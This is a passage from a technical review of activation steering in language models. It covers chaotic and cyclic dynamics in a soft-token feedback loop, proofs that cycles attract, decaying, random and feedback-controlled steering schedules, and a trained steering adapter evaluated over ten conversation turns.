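At very high temperatures, 1/T is so small that the loop shrinks every distance, and all starting points lead to the same resting point. Jones proves this only for temperatures in the thousands, far above any useful setting. At very low temperatures, one token usually dominates, and Σ_p vanishes faster than 1/T grows. The loop then behaves like greedy decoding with a memory of one token and ends in repeating text. Chaos occurs between these extremes. In four long series of unsteered runs, Jones found it at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, interrupted by ranges in which the text repeats.

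Chaos here means that nearby states move apart on average and the loop never repeats within the run. In one region of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with pushes of 6% to 8% of the activation's length, 30% of the settings were chaotic. Some of these runs were only slow to settle, but about three quarters of a random sample of them stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps.

The steering vector is constant in x, so it does not appear in the derivative. It acts indirectly, by changing which tokens compete and how the layers respond. At the same temperature, the readout (the softmax and the averaging) stretched relative differences about 13 times as much per step in chaotic settings as in nearly unsteered ones, while the network's contribution hardly differed. Most of the added instability in this model therefore comes from closer competition between tokens. The concept behind the vector matters little,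 since three random directions made 8% to 13% of settings chaotic, compared with 7% for a vector built from philosophical sentences.

Small changes in the strength of the push can have large effects. At a temperature of 0.70 and a push of 6.42%, the loop writes "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph. At 6.52%, it alternates irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". But if it starts from a state on another cycle, it writes "is it is it" at both strengths.

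This is the two-well system in a real language model. Jones mapped the region by starting from several different states, and also by using the final state at one setting as the starting state for the next. At about a fifth of the settings, both families of loops were present, and the starting state alone determined which one appeared. In ordinary generation, the words in the context could explain this dependence on history, but here only the current vector is carried forward.

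The loop also shows how a state can persist without being an attractor. At a temperature of 0.77, the "is it" cycle merges with an unstable cycle and disappears when the push passes about 6.28%. Just beyond that point, the state still changes only slightly at each pass, so the model writes "is it" for a long time before moving on. The toy system with two wells slows down near its barrier for the same reason. With the push only 0.0003 percentage points past the threshold, the loop took 144 repetitions, or 288 steps, to cross this slow stretch, so an experimenter who stopped after 200 tokens would have seen what looked like a stable cycle. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict the crossing times at four other thresholds, and 42 of 48 predictions were within one repetition.

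### Proving that a cycle attracts

Even a simulation that repeats for thousands of steps could owe its stability to rounding errors. For three cycles, Jones ruled this out with interval arithmetic, in which the computer calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the exact values. The proof for a cycle of eight steps goes as follows:

1. Draw a tiny box around each of the eight computed states, and find ranges that contain F and its derivative everywhere in the boxes.
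2. Show that a correction step similar to Newton's method maps the boxes into themselves. This guarantees exactly one true cycle inside them.
3. Show that the first state differs from the states one, two and four steps later, so the cycle does not secretly repeat after fewer than eight.
4. Multiply the eight derivatives together and show that repeated passes around the cycle shrink every small disturbance.

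A second proof shows that a cycle of two and a cycle of three both attract nearby states at the same temperature and steering strength, so the loop has at least two attractors at those settings.

The guaranteed basins are tiny. For the two-step cycle, the proof covers only states within 2^−681 of its centre, so it doesn't show how large a disturbance the cycle can survive. Jones provides better evidence by repeating runs with the computations grouped differently, which changes only the rounding. The two runs stayed within 1% of each other for 1,500 steps in 182 of 192 repeating loops, while 190 of 192 chaotic pairs separated.

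Each step of the eight-step cycle stretches some direction by a factor between 1.2 and 21. Every direction still shrinks over the whole cycle, because later steps compress what earlier steps stretch. Farid similarly found that stretching does not necessarily compound across layers.

The text alone can also make chaotic dynamics look like a simple cycle. Along another steering direction, the most probable tokens repeated in exactly the same order for 2,000 steps in 65 of 182 chaotic settings, although the underlying probabilities never repeated.

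These loops differ from ordinary generation because the prompt and the window have a fixed length, the loop never chooses a single word, and no earlier text accumulates. Jones also tested somewhat more realistic loops. When Qwen2.5-7B read its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of one, it was chaotic at more than four fifths of the tested temperatures, compared with a third when it read only one. When Jones replaced the exact average in the smaller model with an average of 8 sampled tokens, the slow stretches near a vanished cycle shrank from 120 steps to about 8. The repetition loops that strong steering causes in normal text may have a similar origin, but these proofs do not cover them.

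### What each design can establish

The four designs use the word "attractor" for quite different things:

| Design | State that determines the next step | Evidence of return | What counts as an attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase loop | The latest text | The cycle survives small edits in every round | Two wordings in alternation |
| Debate between models | The whole conversation | Repeated runs end in similar regions | The region of a model's final replies |
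| Loop with inserted text | The full context, or its last 12,000 characters | The final cluster matches the original one | A pattern that passes at least three of four statistical tests |
| Soft-token loop | One vector | The derivatives shrink small disturbances over a cycle | A cycle that nearby states approach |

Only the soft-token loop meets the strict definition from the first section, and it does so by dropping the growing context that makes long outputs hard to understand. The paraphrase loop comes next, since its entire state is visible and its cycle withstands some disturbance. In the debates and the loops with inserted text, researchers observe only a summary of the state. Two contexts can fall into the same cluster and still lead to different continuations, so the system can return to a cluster without returning to its earlier state.

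The paraphrase loop would also be a good test of steering. One could add a vector that makes the text cheerful, say, for ten rounds and then remove it. The model rebuilds its cache in every round and the original prompt is gone, so any lasting effect must come from the current text. If the loop returned to the two wordings it would have reached without steering, an attractor would be the natural explanation. If the text stayed cheerful, that would suggest the wording itself was sustaining the effect.

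## Which ways of steering last longer without damaging the text?

In the twenty-turn test, adding an ordinary steering vector at every token mostly produced repetition. A cleaner vector, such as the one from contrastive covariance steering, delays this damage. Other methods change when they add the vector, adjust the steering to the model's current activations, or train the vector on the kind of text it will be used on. Their results also bear on decay, because if steering a few tokens works as well as steering all of them, something in the context must sustain the behaviour through the unsteered tokens.

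### A push that dies away

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steers hard at the first generated token and then lets the strength fall:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k.

Here t counts tokens from 0, and ω and k set how fast the strength declines. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at token 0, 50 at token 2, 3.2 at token 8 and 0.003 at token 100. The first three tokens receive 88% of all the strength the schedule would ever add, so in practice it mostly steers a short prefix and then fades gradually.

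Xie used a decaying schedule with a sparse-autoencoder direction that makes Gemma 2 models reason step by step. At a constant strength of 600, the 2-billion-parameter model wrote "Since Since Since". With the decaying schedule, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 52.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 22.4% without steering and 69.7% with eight worked examples in the prompt. But starting the answer with the word "to" gave 51.6%. In the smaller model, steering gave 18.9% and starting with "Since" gave 18.4%. A well-chosen first word therefore gives nearly the same accuracy as steering, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

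The comparison with constant steering is not quite fair. A constant strength of 200, one of the lower values Xie tried, adds more in four tokens than the decaying schedule above adds over an answer of any length. Much weaker constant steering might also have avoided the repetition. Xie kept the strength constant for tasks where every word has to show the behaviour. Two directions applied this way made Gemma 2 9B write entirely in lowercase in 91% and 92% of cases, compared with 80% for a written instruction.

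### Steering a random half of the tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector at each token with probability p. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. In Gemma 2 2B, repetition and perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model) both rose with the share of tokens steered.

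Steering fewer tokens alters fewer entries in the cache, which may explain part of the gain in fluency. In the toy calculation for continuous steering, attention eventually multiplied the push by 2.1 when every token was steered. With half the tokens steered, the factor is about 1.4.

Toxicity cannot fall below zero, so if full steering removes most of it, a weaker version will look nearly as good. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show that half the steering interventions are unnecessary in general. For fear and sadness, the method had to steer 70% of the tokens to get over 75% of the full effect, which is close to what we would expect if the effect were proportional to the number of tokens steered. The best strength also tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, so steering fewer tokens partly means steering each one more strongly.

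A second method from the same work gives better evidence that the effect persists through the context. It decides once per text, with probability p, whether to steer, and then steers only the first 32 or 64 tokens of the prompt. When p was 0.5, steering a random half of the tokens increased average fear in Llama about twice as much as this method did with the first 32 tokens. But this method left half the texts unsteered, which halved its average effect. In the texts it did steer, steering only the start of the prompt must have worked about as well as steering half the tokens.

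### Pushing just before the verb

Some behaviours depend on a single word. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, varying where and for how long they added the vector. In one example, they asked Llama to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." while steering it toward the past tense. Steering the generated token just before the verb gave "It was snowing." Steering the verb's own tokens had no effect because it came too late, and steering the last position throughout generation gave "It was a day".

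Longer steering thus produced the right tense but changed what the sentence was about. When the model was free to write any sentence, steering toward the present replaced a sunset over the ocean with a young woman introducing herself as a long-time vegetarian. This still counted as a success because the measure considers grammar and ignores the subject. Klerings and colleagues drew their conclusions about timing from two tenses and three examples per task, all with single-sentence outputs. Still, the pattern agrees with *VERS*, which also steered just before each word that would have expressed a doubt.

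### Measuring the error and correcting it

The schedules described so far don't depend on whether the steering is working. A feedback controller measures the activation's projection on the target direction, subtracts it from a target value, and uses the difference, called the error, to set the next steering adjustment. Engineers usually combine three terms. The proportional term responds to the current error, and the integral term responds to the sum of past errors. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting.

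In the one-well system, x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u, a proportional term alone leaves x short of its target. If the target is 5 and the push is u = 0.6 (5 − x), x settles at 3.75. It cannot settle at 5, because the push there would be zero and x would fall again. An integral term keeps growing as long as any error remains, so it can bring x to 5.

The integral term would also compensate for a growing pull. If x kept only 60% of its value at each step, a constant push of 1 would hold it at 2.5, but the integral term would raise the push to 2 and keep x at 5. As with the selective methods for honesty and compassion, the stronger pull would be visible only in the size of the push.

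Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use all three terms (proportional, integral and derivative), but across layers instead of tokens. Their error at each layer is the difference between the average activations of two sets of example texts. They show that ordinary steering acts like a proportional controller, which leaves some error if something keeps disturbing the activations, and that the integral term removes that error. However, the controller computes its vectors from the example texts in advance, so it does not react if an answer starts to drift a thousand tokens in. They tested it on toxicity, jailbreaks and image style, and none of these tasks measures how long an effect lasts.

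Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use feedback along the text. Their first method, CFP, steers a token if its projection on the target direction is below a threshold. The second, CLABS, keeps a memory. With e_t for the error at token t, it updates a running average

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_(t−1) + β e_t

and steers the token with probability

p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t,

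cut off at 0 and 1. The constant p₀ sets how many tokens the method steers overall.

The running average of errors in CLABS has little influence on steering. With the paper's settings (β = 0.2, κ_p = 1 and κ_i = 0.2), it covers roughly the last five tokens. An isolated error of 0.5 raises the steering probability by 0.52, and the same error at every token raises it by 0.60. In a test on Gemma 2 2B with half the tokens steered, most of the benefit of feedback came from the proportional term, which uses only the current token's error. Toxicity fell by 0.12 without feedback, 0.21 with the proportional term alone and 0.24 with both terms.

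Choosing tokens this way does protect the text. The table gives the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B's answers to general instructions when the model is steered against toxicity. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered.

| Share of tokens steered | Chosen at random | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

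At the smallest shares, CFP and CLABS also had two to three times the effect of random choice on toxicity and emotion. But all versions, including full steering, penalized repeated words when choosing the next token, which may hide some of the loops that constant steering would otherwise cause. Eshraghi and colleagues capped the outputs at 128 tokens, or 256 for the general instructions, and scored each continuation as a whole, so the scores would not show a decline toward the end.

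To prove that CLABS is stable, they assume that the standardised projection s follows

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) s₀ + g m(t) + noise,

where m(t) is 1 if the method steers token t and 0 otherwise, g is the effect of one push, and s₀ is the level without steering. This is the one-well system again, with φ in place of 0.8. The proof takes the return to s₀ for granted, so the controller's success is no evidence that real text behaves this way. Estimating φ from answers in which steering stops halfway would test the assumption, provided the experimenter separates the effects of the words and the cache.

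### Ten turns with a trained adapter

*DIAL* (2026), short for Distilled Instruction-Adherence Levels, trains a small network, or adapter, to do the steering and leaves the model itself unchanged. The training signal comes from the model's own response to instructions. At each step, the method computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without an instruction such as "Write like Shakespeare", and combines them as

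π_α ∝ π_without^(1−α) · π_with^α.

At α = 1 the model just follows the instruction. At α = 2 the instruction's effect on the log-odds doubles. For example, if the instruction alone raises the log-odds of one word over another from −2 to 1, α = 2 raises them to 4.

The adapter learns to produce these probabilities by editing the activations at one layer, without the instruction in the model's context. For each token, it reads the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations, then computes a direction and a minimum projection onto it. If the activation's projection is below the minimum, the adapter raises it. Activation capping is similar but uses a fixed direction and minimum.

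Most of the tests use single replies of at most 128 tokens, but one runs for ten turns. In that test, Gemma 2 9B answered ten unrelated requests in one conversation for each concept, and the concepts were not in the adapter's training data. Two judge models scored every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is low if any one of them is low. The adapter steered every token at α = 2. One baseline gave the concept in a prompt in the first turn. The other, DIAL-LoRA, trained a small change to the model's weights on the same signal and took the concept from a line at the start of its first reply.

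| Method | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Written prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DIAL-LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

DIAL lasted longest, but it is also the clearest case of steering that fades while still being applied. Its concept score fell by more than half, whereas in the twenty-turn test of contrastive activation addition, mainly fluency fell. The requests from late in the DIAL conversation scored 0.65 points higher when asked alone, so their difficulty can't explain the decline.

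The concept carried over only weakly through the text here. Its score dropped from 1.44 to 0.64 in the second turn, even though the context still contained both the written prompt and a reply that expressed the concept. A new request on another subject evidently weakens a concept much more than continuing the same answer does.

DIAL's adapter, however, computes a new edit for every token instead of applying a constant push, and it was originally trained only on single exchanges. In a long conversation, the activations are unfamiliar, so the adapter may push too little or in the wrong direction. To test this, the researchers trained a new adapter with one to four unrelated turns placed before half of the training requests and changed nothing else. Its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, around the 1.39 that the original adapter scored on single requests.

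Both adapters steer the same underlying model, so any pull toward its default behaviour should be the same for both. A fixed pull therefore cannot explain the original decline by itself, and much of that decline came from a mismatch between training and use. There may still be a pull, because the new adapter may have learned to counter it with larger edits as the conversation grows. Recording the average size of each adapter's edits at each turn would show which explanation is right. If the original adapter's edits shrink while the new one's stay level, the adapter caused the fading. If the new adapter's edits have to grow, something in the model or the context is counteracting them.

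*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed vector is brittle in long medical reports because the model receives the same push even after its text has drifted from the reference reports used in training. It too uses a small network to compute each edit from the current activation. The corresponding fix for an ordinary steering vector would be to rebuild it from examples late in a long context, but in the exploratory test with the psychopathic persona, the original vector still steered best.

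Long-context training took 12.0 hours on one graphics processor instead of 4.06, yet DIAL-LoRA still scored only 0.12 at turn 10 when it received the concept once. With the adapter, the model runs at 96% to 99% of its normal speed. Repeating the written prompt in every turn requires no training and scored 1.34 at turn 10. Adding the original adapter to the repeated prompt raised this to 1.47. It makes sense to try the repeated prompt first if the only goal is for a concept to last through a conversation.

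Steering every token also works better for instructions about the whole reply, such as its length or format, than for instructions about particular words or places. In a version of DIAL trained on a wider range of instructions, steering without a written prompt satisfied 73% of the first kind but only 48.5% of the second. It succeeded 10.5% of the time when an exact word had to appear at an exact position.

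### Short outputs hide the differences

The decaying schedule and the random one can look equally good after a hundred tokens. Once the decaying push has faded, however, only the text and the cache sustain the behaviour, as with the short prefixes of Zhu and Zhu, whereas the random schedule keeps renewing the push. A change of subject by the user at token 2,000 should therefore disrupt the decaying schedule much more than the random one, and the drop at DIAL's second turn suggests that the difference could be large.

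No study has yet compared how long the schedules and feedback methods keep working without damaging the text. The studies of tense and of token choice cover only a sentence or a few paragraphs, and Xie's problems need only a few lines of working. The better evidence on long outputs comes from sparse steering in *VERS*, covariance steering over twenty turns and DIAL over ten, each tested on a different behaviour with a different measure of quality. The long-context test of SKOP used long prompts, not long steered answers.

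A fair comparison would use one vector and one behaviour that can be present or absent in any paragraph, such as a cheerful tone. Experimenters would first set each method's strength so that all the methods have the same effect on the opening paragraph. The model would then write several thousand tokens, with a neutral change of subject halfway, and judges would score tone and fluency separately for every paragraph. If the tone returned after the change under the random and feedback schedules but not under the decaying one, the context alone would have been too weak to sustain the behaviour. If it returned under all of them, continued steering would have been unnecessary for that behaviour.
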